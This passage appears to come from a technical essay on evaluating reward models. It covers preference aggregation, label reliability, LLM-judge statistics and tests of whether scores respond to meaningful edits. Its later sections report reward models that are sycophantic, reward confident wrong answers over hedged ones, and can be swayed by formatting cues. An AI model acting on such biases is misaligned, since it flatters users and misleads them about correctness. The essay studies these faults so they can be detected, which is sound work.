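The result in the 60/40 example depends on everyone always picking their favourite. If labellers instead chose with Bradley–Terry noise in those same units, people with a mild preference would often pick the other response, and A would win only about 44 percent of the time. B would then come out ahead, but by 0.24 instead of 1.4. Noise can therefore make the labels reflect some of the intensity of people's preferences, but a developer who doesn't know how noisy the labellers are can't work out that intensity from the labels.

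Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled preference learning ranks responses by Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the alternatives. This ranking matches the ranking by average utility if the hidden variation is independent across responses and has the same distribution for each. A paragraph on Pell Grants breaks this condition because it divides users far more than a paragraph on deadlines does. They also prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities, even with unlimited comparisons.

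Average utility may not be the right target, though. It assumes that one person's unit is worth the same as another's, and people's choices between responses provide no evidence of that. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Developers can look for signs of hidden context. One proposed method estimates a distribution of utilities for each response instead of a single score. In a test of one version on Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, the text accounted for 89 percent of the estimated variation in utility when the model learned from the helpfulness data alone, 77 percent for harmlessness alone, and 53 percent for the two combined. The model had no record of which criterion applied to which comparison, so the drop to 53 percent is a useful warning of hidden context. The estimates assume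 a bell-shaped distribution for each response, and they can't show whose preferences are stronger.

### Labels that carry more than a choice

Labellers often record how strongly they prefer one response to another. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale without a tie. Almost everyone then reduces these ratings to chosen and rejected responses for the Bradley–Terry loss, discarding the strength of the preference.

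Ratings of single responses can supply the missing level. When a developer trains the model to predict each rating, the squared error splits into the error in differences between responses to the same prompt and the error in the prompt's average. The Bradley–Terry loss has no equivalent of the second part. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical models with the correct averages, with averages shuffled among prompts, and with the loss term for averages removed. At the larger of two model sizes, removing the term gave the best accuracy within prompts, 76.1 percent against 75.3 for the correct averages. But the responses that model selected across prompts had ratings 0.12 points lower, so a developer who chose a data filter by pairwise accuracy would have picked the worse model.

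Correcting raw scores with an adjustment fitted to other responses' scores brought no clear gain. Ratings also require the strong assumptions that raters use the scale in the same way and that a step from 1 to 2 is worth as much as a step from 3 to 4.

Some developers collect ratings of several attributes, such as correctness, coherence and verbosity, and train the model to predict each one. Each attribute then has its own level, but the developers must still decide how to combine them. A plain average gives a point of coherence the same weight as a point of correctness, whether or not anyone considers them equally important. Attribute scores also tend to rise and fall together. Because such ratings are expensive, *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a Bradley–Terry score and attribute scores on one shared network.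 The paper reports that a model with 7 billion parameters outperformed a baseline with 70 billion. One variant averages the two kinds of score. This is harmless for comparing responses to the same prompt if the scores' units are compatible, but it is a problem across prompts because the Bradley–Terry score has no fixed zero, while the attribute scores do.

ResponseRank uses the strength of preferences without requiring labellers to rate it. It sorts comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest, using a signal such as how quickly the labeller answered, and trains the model to give stronger preferences larger gaps. It sorts only within groups, such as one labeller's answers, because people read at different speeds and the same answer time may indicate different strengths. The signal only needs to rise or fall consistently with strength inside each group. Under further assumptions,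 ranking the gaps fixes utilities up to a linear transformation, which makes the intervals meaningful. It doesn't fix levels across prompts if every comparison stays within one prompt, since an amount added to both responses' scores still cancels.

Preference strength is hard to measure well. On a dataset of real preferences between texts, Kaufmann and colleagues gained 3.0 percentage points over Bradley–Terry on the benchmark RewardBench 2 when they used agreement among four annotators. Labellers' own statements that a preference was slight or clear added 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant, and response times did not help. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of strength. In the 60/40 example, it shows that most people favour A but not that the minority cares five times as much.

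*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that reward models make too many distinctions. For example, Novak Djokovic (men's singles) and Robert Farah (men's doubles) are both correct answers when a system is asked to name a 2019 Wimbledon winner, but one popular reward model gave Djokovic −1.3 and Farah −19.3. It gave Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year, −18.8, slightly higher than Farah. Benchmarks that test only whether a good answer beats a bad one mostly miss the differences in score among good answers, but a policy can learn from those differences.

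Their remedy is to score each response several times, randomly switching off a small part of the network each time, and to use the variation to estimate how uncertain each score is. Responses whose scores are probably close enough go into one group, and the groups are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. On prompts with several equally good answers, one reward model then treated 79 percent of equal pairs as equal, up from 41 percent. It ordered 83 percent of unequal pairs correctly and by a clear enough margin, down from 97 percent. Policies trained on grouped scores were clearly better than those trained on raw scores in 10 of 24 comparisons and not significantly worse in any, but every policy started from the same language model.

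The integers are no more an interval scale than the raw scores were. The step from 1 to 2 equals the step from 2 to 3 only because the procedure numbers the groups consecutively, and the numbering restarts with each batch of responses. Grouping also removes only the score differences that the network is uncertain about, so a reward model's confident preference for bullet points would remain.

The table gives the readings that each method can earn and the condition attached to each.

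| Method | Order within a prompt | Intervals | Absolute level across prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry on chosen/rejected pairs | Yes, if the choices fit one set of scores | Only if labellers' biases follow the logistic curve equally for all pairs | No, though a trained network's levels may be informative |
| Ratings of single responses | Yes | If the steps on the scale are equal | If raters share one scale |
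| Ratings of several attributes | Yes for each attribute; overall, it depends on the weights | For each attribute, if the steps are equal | For each attribute, if raters share one scale |
| ResponseRank | Yes | Yes, up to the choice of unit, if the signal tracks strength | No |
| Grouping into coarse levels | Yes, with ties | No | No |

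## Checking the human labels before trusting a score built on them

Every method for turning comparisons into scores assumes that the labels record preferences. This includes the Bradley–Terry model, which allows for labellers who choose inconsistently, and methods for finding hidden context, which allow for labellers who want different things. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri et al., 2026) argues that developers should test this assumption before deciding how to combine labels, because no way of combining them can recover a preference that a labeller never had.

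About sixty years of survey research and psychology suggests that people's answers don't always reflect opinions they already held. In 1964, Converse reported that when people answered the same question on certain political issues months apart, their answers were only weakly related. Many seemed to answer despite having no opinion, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Experiments have also found that people often form a preference while answering. For example, they choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" than when it is described as having a "10% mortality rate".

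Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses into four kinds and propose checks that help to detect each.

| Kind of response | Where it comes from | Check | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but answers anyway | Show the same item again in a later session | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a preference on the spot from whatever stands out | Reword the item without changing its meaning | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
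| Measurement artifact | The annotator misreads the task, rushes or misuses the scale | Swap the order of the responses, and look for high ratings of obvious failures | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real attitude, though perhaps an unsettled one | See whether answers hold up under all of these checks and fit the annotator's answers to related items | Train on it |

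If someone's rating of the same item changes between sessions, it could be a non-attitude or a constructed preference. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish the two by asking whether the content gives anyone a reason to prefer one rating to another. The checks don't detect annotators who each apply their own reading of "helpful" consistently.

### Repeated and reworded items in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, the dataset of rated conversations, for near-identical material that the same participant had rated more than once. They found 683 pairs and counted a pair as inconsistent if its ratings differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale, as 136 (20 percent) did. In 44 of the inconsistent pairs, the prompt, response and model were identical, yet the ratings differed by 35 points on average.

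They classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One participant rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could reasonably seem either balanced or evasive. A third gave 47 and 1 to a response that just repeated the prompt.

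These cases show that ratings of identical text can vary greatly, but not how common each kind is, because the researchers classified only inconsistent pairs. The classification also relies on their view of what people could plausibly care about, so it isn't surprising that every greeting was classified as a non-attitude. Some of the variation may have arisen because participants rated opening answers side by side, so the same greeting could look fine next to a garbled reply and dull next to a warmer one.

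The second dataset is *PluriHarms* (2026), in which US-based annotators rated how harmful prompts are, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts and 673 cases in which one annotator rated both prompts in a pair. They judged the prompts in three of the pairs to be equivalent. In 16.7 percent of the 281 cases involving these pairs, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of the same request. In the other four pairs, one prompt seemed clearly worse than the other. For example, one pair had two versions of a story about animal cruelty, one more graphic than the other. In 7.9 percent of the 392 cases involving these four pairs, the annotator rated the milder prompt more than 15 points higher.

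Annotators never rated the same wording twice, so the data can't fully separate the effect of wording from ordinary variation between two ratings. Comparing the averages helps a little. The two reactor prompts averaged 79.6 and 64.7, which suggests that the wording mattered. The two versions of a question about reverse-engineering an app averaged 48.2 and 49.3, but 22 percent of annotators rated them more than 30 points apart, which looks more like noise, or like different annotators reacting to different words. One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and seven pairs are too few to generalize from.

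### Whose votes decide the majority label

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistency affects the combined labels. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each annotator, they divided the variance of the ratings within a theme by the variance expected from the same number of that annotator's ratings drawn at random. A ratio near 1 means that the annotator's ratings vary about as much within a theme as they do overall.

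The more consistent annotators, those with below-median ratios, rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than those above the median. This figure is the gap between the two halves, although the abstract presents it as the shift in mean ratings from filtering out inconsistent annotators. If the halves are equal in size, dropping the less consistent half raises the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

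The researchers also simulated panels of five annotators, labeling a prompt harmful if most of the panel rated it above the midpoint of the scale. They report that removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority label for 18.6 percent of prompts. In an appendix, they count 17 flipped prompts when only the more consistent half votes and 11 when only the less consistent half does, but they don't derive the percentage from these counts.

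The result shows that majority labels from small panels depend a good deal on who is on the panel. It is weaker evidence that the filtered labels are better, because the ratio measures spread across different prompts. An annotator who rates three privacy prompts at 30, 60 and 95 because they differ in severity could look less consistent than one who rates all three at 90. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce better reward models. They found that demographic, political and psychological traits barely predicted the ratio, so a developer probably couldn't screen for it in advance.

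### Choosing between two concrete answers

One objection is that reward models usually learn from choices between two actual answers, which should be easier than a survey question about an abstract issue. Ghafouri and colleagues partly concede this, writing that such a comparison is "sometimes a more direct task" and that stable preferences probably support many judgements where one answer is clearly better. They are mainly concerned with value-laden, ambiguous or unfamiliar material. Their evidence doesn't test the objection, since both datasets contain ratings rather than choices between pairs.

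*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of whether people repeat their preferences. Participants compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, one written with access to personal memories and one without. Three days later, ten of them repeated some of the comparisons and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68.0 percent). They repeated their choice 73.9 percent of the time when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6 percent of the time when they had called it "slightly better". Their choices were not stable even though they had concrete answers to compare.

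*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether annotators notice when their choice has been switched. Fifty people picked the better of two responses and then justified their choice. In 200 trials, the page secretly showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and they failed to detect 91 percent of these swaps. A written justification is therefore poor evidence that an annotator had a firm preference. The result doesn't prove that the original choices were arbitrary, because people may forget which of two unfamiliar texts they picked, and some of the justifications matched the original choice rather than the swapped one.

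Human labels can also be very reliable. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators' ratings of 300 responses had an average correlation of 0.967. Because reliability varies, a developer has to measure it for each set of labels. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats to judge an individual annotator, which means 300 to 400 labels per person if 5 percent are repeated. At 50 cents a label, repeating 5 percent of 10,000 labels would cost $250.

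### How label noise caps measured accuracy

Noisy labels limit how accurate a reward model can appear. Suppose every pair has a correct answer and each annotator picks it with probability p. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If two annotators each label a pair correctly with probability p, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If they agree on 68 percent of pairs, p is 0.8, because 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. (The equation also allows p = 0.2, which would mean that annotators are usually wrong.) A perfect model would match only 80 percent of a single annotator's labels, since the other 20 percent are wrong. A model that is right 90 percent of the time would match 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 percent, if its errors are unrelated to the annotator's.

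Taking the majority of three labels raises the ceiling on measured accuracy to about 90 percent. Reported accuracies are therefore hard to compare unless developers say how many people labelled each test pair and how often the labellers agreed.

The calculation assumes that a correct answer exists, that one error rate applies to all annotators and all pairs, and that annotators err independently. None of these assumptions is likely to hold exactly, and pairs clearly differ in difficulty. Suppose annotators always label 36 percent of pairs correctly and guess on the rest. They still agree 68 percent of the time, but a perfect model matches only 68 percent of their labels. If annotators err independently and do no worse than chance on any pair, 68 percent agreement puts the ceiling between 68 and 80 percent.

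The formula overestimates annotators' accuracy when they share a bias. If they all favor long answers, for example, they will agree more often without being right more often. A reward model that learns the same bias could match their labels more often than a perfect model would, so a model that beats the ceiling may have learned the annotators' mistakes. Where people want different things, as in the earlier 60/40 example, there is no single correct answer for p to refer to.

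The 68.0 percent in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* comes from people agreeing with themselves, so it leaves out differences between people. Under the same assumptions, a "much better" label would match the participant's lasting preference about 85 percent of the time and a "slightly better" label about 71 percent. These figures are rough because only ten people took part and the formula, which allows for only two outcomes, ignores switches to "about the same".

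Noise in the training labels has a different effect from noise in the test labels. Wu trained reward models on Bai and colleagues' comparisons after randomly reversing some of the labels. Reversing 10 percent lowered pairwise accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But the average score gap between preferred and rejected responses halved when about 16 percent of labels were reversed for a small model, and 33 percent for a larger one. The Bradley–Terry formula explains why. If 90 percent of labels favour A, the gap is 2.2. Randomly reversing a tenth of all the labels leaves 82 percent favouring A and reduces the gap to 1.5, but A still ranks first. A developer who checks only accuracy could easily miss the smaller gap, which affects what a policy learns.

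The damage also depends on which labels are wrong. When Wu reversed the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest gaps, the signal almost disappeared, while reversing the 30 percent with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Real annotators probably make most of their errors on pairs with small gaps.

### Correcting a correlation for unreliable labels

Psychologists have a general formula for the same problem, called the correction for attenuation:

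corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

The formula for correcting a correlation for random measurement error follows from a model in which an observed score equals a true value plus an error. In this model, reliability is the share of a score's variance that comes from true values. Random error increases the variance of each measure but not their covariance, so it lowers the correlation between them.

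We can record a choice of the first answer as 1 and the second as −1. If the correct answer is first as often as second, the labels of two annotators who agree on 68 percent of pairs correlate at 0.36, which is the reliability of a single label. A model that matches 74 percent of labels has a correlation of 0.48 with them. If we treat the model's choice as perfectly reliable, because it picks the same answer every time, the corrected correlation is 0.48 / √(0.36 × 1) = 0.8. A model with that correlation is right 90 percent of the time, as before.

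If the model's choices change when someone rewords the answers, its reliability is below 1, and correcting for that raises the correlation further. The higher figure would describe an idealized model without this weakness, so a developer who plans to use the real model should correct only for errors in the labels.

The correction requires the reliability of the labels actually used. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected human preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split the data into random halves, and found correlations of 0.966 and 0.975 between the halves' results. This shows that the pooled preferences are reproducible, but single labels could still be very noisy. The formula also assumes that errors in the two measures are unrelated. If the annotators and the reward model both rate long answers higher because of their length, the observed correlation is already too high,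 and the correction raises it further.

### Splitting the error by source

A single reliability figure combines several kinds of error. Generalizability theory, an extension of classical test theory, estimates each one separately. Researchers collect ratings while varying several conditions, such as the annotator and the wording, and use analysis of variance to estimate how much error each contributes. They can then predict how reliable a different design would be.

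Suppose many annotators rate the harmfulness of a set of prompts, each in several equivalent wordings. Of 100 units of variance in the ratings, 50 come from real differences between prompts, 20 from some annotators being stricter than others, 5 from wording and 25 from everything else. The dependability of a single rating is the share that comes from real differences between prompts, which is 50/100, or 0.50. If five annotators rate one wording and we average their ratings, the annotator part shrinks to 4 and the leftover part to 5, but the wording part stays at 5. Dependability rises to 50/64, or 0.78. Even an unlimited number of annotators would reach only 50/55, or 0.91, because they would all be rating the same wording. Past some point, a developer gains more from adding wordings than from adding annotators.

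Which labeling errors matter depends on the decision. An annotator's strictness affects whether a prompt passes a cutoff, but it largely cancels when the same annotator compares two responses. Interpreting the variation that remains also requires having annotators label some items more than once. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators judged how similar two responses were and gave stable answers when they saw the same pair again. Yet their agreement with one another was only 0.373 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Most of that disagreement seems to reflect lasting differences between people. Averaging the labels would hide those differences, and whether that is acceptable depends on what the score is for.

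### Reliability statistics for automated judges

Developers increasingly use language models as judges and apply reliability statistics to them too. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) tested one such statistic, KR-20, which measures internal consistency. KR-20 is high when responses that meet one criterion on a checklist also tend to meet the others.

Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten claims, and each answer was built to contain a known set of them. A judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, then marked every claim as present or absent. On the 180 answers with usable output, 4.72 percent of its verdicts were wrong. KR-20 was 0.522 when calculated from the judge's verdicts and 0.523 when calculated from the claims each answer actually contained.

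A flawless judge would therefore have got about the same KR-20. It is low because Zhu chose the claims in each answer almost independently, so an answer with one correct claim was only slightly more likely to contain another. With ten claims, their average correlation of 0.098 implies a KR-20 of 0.52, whoever marks them. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.72 percent, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 when answers were all about equally complete to 0.68 when they varied widely. A judge with a 20 percent error rate got 0.457 on a varied set, slightly more than the 0.451 that a judge with a 10 percent error rate got on a narrower set.

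The near-tie was partly a coincidence. If the judge had made its errors independently, KR-20 would have averaged 0.470, but the errors clustered in certain questions and answers, which raised the coefficient. Even without the near-tie, KR-20 couldn't separate the judge's errors from differences between the answers, because nothing about the judge varies when there is only one judge and one instruction. Comparing the verdicts with known correct ones is more informative. This judge accepted 10.4 percent of absent claims and rejected only 0.1 percent of present ones, so it was far too lenient.

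Human agreement statistics also depend on the items. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators checked 200 pairs of test items. One accepted all of them and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5 percent of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was zero because they accepted nearly every pair, so the agreement expected by chance was also 99.5 percent.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, give the judge four versions of the same instruction: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with some words replaced by synonyms. Their model belongs to item response theory, the family that includes the Rasch model. It estimates one underlying quality for each response, along with separate parameters for each wording that describe how sharply the judge distinguishes quality and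 where it moves from one rating to the next.

They then calculate how much the judge's measurements vary between wordings and how high its "marginal reliability" is. Marginal reliability is the variance of the estimated qualities divided by the sum of that variance and the average uncertainty. They want the variation to be below 0.1 and the reliability to be above 0.7. None of the seven judges met both standards on every criterion. For helpfulness on one dataset, GPT-4o passed with 0.08 and 0.84, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini failed with 0.30 and 0.67.

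Zhu accepts that varying the wording captures something about the judge, but objects to Choi and colleagues' interpretation of low marginal reliability as a sign that a model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". Marginal reliability also depends on how much the responses differ in quality. If the average uncertainty is 0.3, reliability is 0.75 when the responses' estimated qualities have a variance of 0.9, but 0.50 when the responses are more similar, with a variance of 0.3. The judge is equally precise in both cases but fails the 0.7 standard in the second. In Choi and colleagues' results, all seven judges scored between 0.34 and 0.53 on whether a chatbot's reply was understandable. They may all be bad at judging this, but the same result could occur if nearly every reply was understandable.

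Zhu's argument about what researchers can identify from these statistics also applies to reward models, because it concerns study design, not the type of scorer. Any reliability ratio for a reward model also depends on how much the tested responses vary. Zhu's numbers come from one judge on an artificial task, so they are a poor guide to how often a reward model errs.

The methods carry over less directly. KR-20 needs a checklist, so it could apply to a rubric-based reward but not to a model that returns one number. A standard reward model also has no scoring instruction to reword. A developer could instead reword the responses while keeping their meaning, or train several copies of the model on different samples of the labels, and measure how much the scores change. A few versions won't be enough, because estimates from small studies vary widely. In Zhu's simulations of a judge whose verdicts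 depended only on the wording, dependability estimates from studies with three wordings averaged 0.87 but mostly ranged from 0.67 to 0.99.

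## Testing whether the score responds to the right changes in a text

If a reward model's score doesn't change when someone rewords an answer, the score may depend on the answer's meaning, or it may depend on very little in the answer at all. To tell which, we also need to test edits that should change the score. Suppose a housing office's AI assistant correctly tells a tenant to reply to her landlord within 14 days. Turning the paragraphs into bullet points leaves the advice as good as before, so a helpfulness score should barely change. Changing 14 to 40 could lead the tenant to miss the deadline and lose her home, so the score should fall.

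*A Judge Should Know What Changed* measures the two halves of this test separately. Invariance, S, is the share of construct-preserving edits after which the verdict stays the same. Sensitivity, R, is the share of construct-changing edits after which the verdict changes. A scorer that gives every text 1.7 has an S of 1 and an R of 0, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has an S of 0 and an R of 1. Both average 0.5, so a single combined number can't be used to distinguish them. Neither measure limits the other, so a developer could show that a score withstands every format change anyone has thought of and still have no evidence that it would drop if a deadline in the text were wrong.

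In Messick's terms, low invariance is a sign of construct-irrelevant variance, and low sensitivity is a sign of construct underrepresentation. The construct determines which edits count as neutral, regardless of their size. For example, a more formal tone is neutral if the score is meant to measure accuracy, but not if it is meant to measure friendliness.

### Seven judges and claims that go too far

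The study applied these measures to language models acting as judges, not to reward models, and tested only one construct, whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. For example, if the original claim is that a method may improve performance in one basin, saying "in all basins" widens the claim, while saying that the method "substantially and consistently" improves performance makes it firmer. The study used four kinds of edit that widen a claim, three that make it firmer, and five that should do neither, such as reordering the clauses.

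One language model wrote the edits and a model from a different family checked them. Three people then compared each edited sentence with the original, without knowing which was which, and decided whether either claimed more than the evidence allowed. If the checking model had made that decision, the test set would have left out most of the hard cases, because the model recognized only 24.1 percent of the widening edits and 8.8 percent of the firming ones as claiming more.

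The three annotators labelled 478 pairs and agreed about 85 percent of the time. The researchers had decided in advance to drop any kind of edit with agreement below 75 percent, which removed both of the neutral edits that changed length. Early versions of the padding added new claims, such as "as is well known". Even after the researchers fixed that, one annotator kept treating a more precise description as a change in the claim. The invariance figure therefore covers format, tone and word order, but not length.

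Each judge graded the sentences, and the researchers turned the grades into verdicts using a cutoff that kept the judge's invariance at 0.90 or above. The seven judges averaged 0.945 for invariance and 0.319 for sensitivity, meaning they changed their verdicts after about 5 percent of the edits that should have made no difference and only 32 percent of those that should have. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest sensitivity, at 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout had the lowest, at 0.093. Widening edits changed the verdict 38 percent of the time, and firming edits 26 percent. Removing a hedge such as "may" changed it only 21 percent of the time.

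Part of the gap between 0.945 and 0.319 may come from the cutoffs. A judge whose grade moved in the right direction, but not far enough to change the verdict, counts as having missed the edit. But the paper's definition of sensitivity counts a change in either direction, so a judge that graded the exaggerated claim higher would also count as sensitive. I would not treat 0.319 as a precise estimate, but a gap this large, with the same ordering in all seven judges, is hard to explain by the cutoffs alone.

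The researchers also did not run several analyses they had planned. The abstract and conclusion state that pressure to be accurate makes models' claims narrower but firmer, although the results section lists this effect as not measured. Nobody has yet tested whether combining several judges, or asking one judge repeatedly, raises invariance without raising sensitivity. A finer verdict scale and a newly labelled test set are also still only planned. The paper says it covers four domains but doesn't name them, and all the edits it describes are to scientific sentences. It provides good evidence that a scorer can be steady and still miss changes that matter, but it doesn't show how often reward models do this.

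### Test sets that surface features can solve

Ordinary benchmarks could easily fail to reveal low sensitivity. If the better answer in a test pair usually differs from the worse one in length or layout, a scorer can pick it without assessing its quality. To test how well such surface features predict the labels, the same researchers trained deliberately crude predictors on public sets of labelled responses. One used only length, another used counts of features such as punctuation, digits and hedging words, and a third used short strings of characters.

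| Test set | Labels matched by a surface-only predictor comparing two responses |
|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench (human votes) | 67.4% |

Random guessing would match 50 percent. The paper reports a range of 55 to 67 percent across five public datasets, but the fifth, HelpSteer2, contains ratings of single responses and has no pairs to predict.

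RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, was meant to control for length by keeping the preferred response no longer than the other. In the released data, the preferred response is longer in 40.3 percent of pairs, so picking the shorter response is right 59.7 percent of the time. The control therefore reversed the link between length and preference instead of removing it. RM-Bench, which comes closest to chance, presents every pair in three styles, which makes style less useful for guessing the label.

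Surface features alone get a predictor to 62 percent accuracy on RewardBench, so 65 percent accuracy would be weak evidence that a reward model had learned anything more. The figures don't show that a model with 95 percent accuracy has learned only surface features. The crude predictors also learned from each set's own labels, and the cues they found carried over poorly in the two cases where the researchers could test them on another set. A reward model trained on other data may not have learned the same cues.

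A reward model's score can respond to formatting that has no bearing on whether an answer is correct. In all of RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct response puts its final answer in a box and the incorrect one puts it under a heading. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics, and accuracy fell from above 95 percent to as low as 73 percent.

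### Length, format and agreement in reward models

The swap is one of 28 kinds of edit in reWordBench. For most of the others, the benchmark applies the same change to both responses and checks whether the better one still scores higher. This helps because few edits meant to be neutral are perfectly so. Ten quotation marks around an answer make it slightly worse, but adding them to both answers should not change which is better.

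Wu and colleagues found that edits that should not change which response is better substantially reduced the accuracy of all the leading reward models they tested, sometimes to below chance. For a reward model they trained in the standard way, accuracy across the edits fell from 93.6 to 78.3 percent on ordinary chat and from 86.6 to 65.9 percent on reasoning. Paraphrasing alone lowered accuracy by about 5 points in each. Some edits were more extreme than any a user is likely to make, such as marking every line of the correct program "# bad" and every line of the wrong one "# good". The drops understate how many rankings changed, because each ranking that an edit corrected offset one that it made wrong.

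*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) credits Singhal and colleagues (2024) with finding length bias, in which reward models often score long responses highly whether or not they are helpful. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) complicates that finding. It tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 180 words each), and a wordier version of the correct answer that averaged 477 words. A model that judged correctness should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, whichever version of the correct answer it sees.

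None of the five reward models consistently preferred correct answers when length varied. The oldest could hardly tell right from wrong at normal length but usually preferred a long correct answer to a short wrong one. Several newer models preferred short wrong answers to long correct ones. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. A rewrite that nearly triples an answer's length could also introduce mistakes or bury the result, which would justify some of the penalty. RewardBench would be poorly suited to detecting a bias toward short answers, because that bias improves scores there.

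Hedging shows why a sensitivity test must specify which way the score should move. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers. A sensible score would rank a plain correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one, and a confident wrong one. All five models tended to reverse the last two, preferring confident wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Hedging a correct answer also reduced the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6 percent.

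Fein and colleagues also report that current reward models are sycophantic, meaning they give higher scores to responses that agree with the user. They class sycophancy as one of the harder biases to correct, because removing a single direction from the model's internal representation reduced the effects of length and hedging but not this one. This fits with the fact that agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong, whereas an answer's length can be measured without looking at the question.

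Fewer studies test whether reward scores respond to changes that should matter. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) come closest in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*. They had GPT-4o make the preferred response in a pair worse, or the rejected one better, on one of 15 attributes at a time, such as correctness or harmlessness, and recorded how often the reward model's preference flipped. Only one of the three small models they tested had been trained on Bai and colleagues' harmlessness comparisons. Its preferences on those comparisons depended most on harmlessness and related attributes, which is the result expected from a working sensitivity test.

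Individual cases were less reassuring. When a user asked about betting on dog fights, that same model scored a refusal higher after GPT-4o rewrote it to be disrespectful. Jiang and colleagues found a similar preference for disrespect in two larger models. It is hard to infer sensitivity from their flip rates, because a response that scores far above the alternative can get much worse and still score higher, and no person checked that each edit made the response better or worse as intended.

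### Scoring every one-word answer

Edits test only the features that someone thinks to edit. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) avoided having to choose features by scoring every possible single-token answer to a question. A token is the word or word fragment that a language model handles as one unit. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies, which contained about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens.

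Positive words generally scored higher, as they should, but the models differed considerably. Of two models from the same developer, one ranked "love" at or near the top and the other ranked "freedom" there. Both also gave some of their lowest scores to words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suspect that these words appear disproportionately in the rejected responses in safety training data, and that the models therefore learned to penalize the words along with the abuse.

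Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. All ten models showed this pattern when asked about the "best" thing, but only two still showed it clearly after Christian and colleagues adjusted for how positive each word is. After the same adjustment, the pattern remained in eight models for the "worst" thing. They suggest that word frequency in the underlying language model's training text affects the score. A follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), explores this idea with controlled training experiments.

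Replacing "best" with "worst" in the question tests the score's sensitivity, since a good answer to one question should be a bad answer to the other. Scores mostly changed accordingly, but a few answers, including "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both. A noncommittal answer can be reasonable for either question, but a score like this could favor evasiveness.

Christian and colleagues also compared the models' rankings with votes from a website where over 12,000 people had chosen between pairs of things, people and concepts. The average rank correlation between a model and the voters was 0.29 (Kendall's τ), so they put about 65 percent of pairs in the same order, ignoring ties. Two models agreed with each other on about 78 percent. The voters ranked "Black people" around 200th of some 7,500 items, while the models ranked it around 6,600th on average. The voters were not a representative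 sample, and they were asked which of two items they rank higher, which is not the question the models answered. Reward models also seldom have to score one-word answers, so the study is more useful for deciding what to test in full responses than for showing how the models score them.

### A protocol for one reward model

The housing office could use the following edits to test whether its score reflects how much an answer helps the tenant.

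| Edit | Example | What the score should do |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Turn bullet points into prose | Stay about the same |
| Tone | Make the wording more formal | Stay about the same |
| Closing line | Add a friendly sign-off | Stay about the same |
| Padding | Use more words for the same advice | Stay about the same |
| Wrong fact | Change a 14-day deadline to 40 | Fall |
| Missing step | Replace "keep a copy" with a remark of equal length | Fall |
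| Lost condition | Replace "if your contract is fixed-term" with "in most cases" | Fall |
| Repair | Correct a mistake in a real answer | Rise |
| User's belief | Add "I think I have 40 days" to the question | Keep the correct answer as far ahead of one that agrees |

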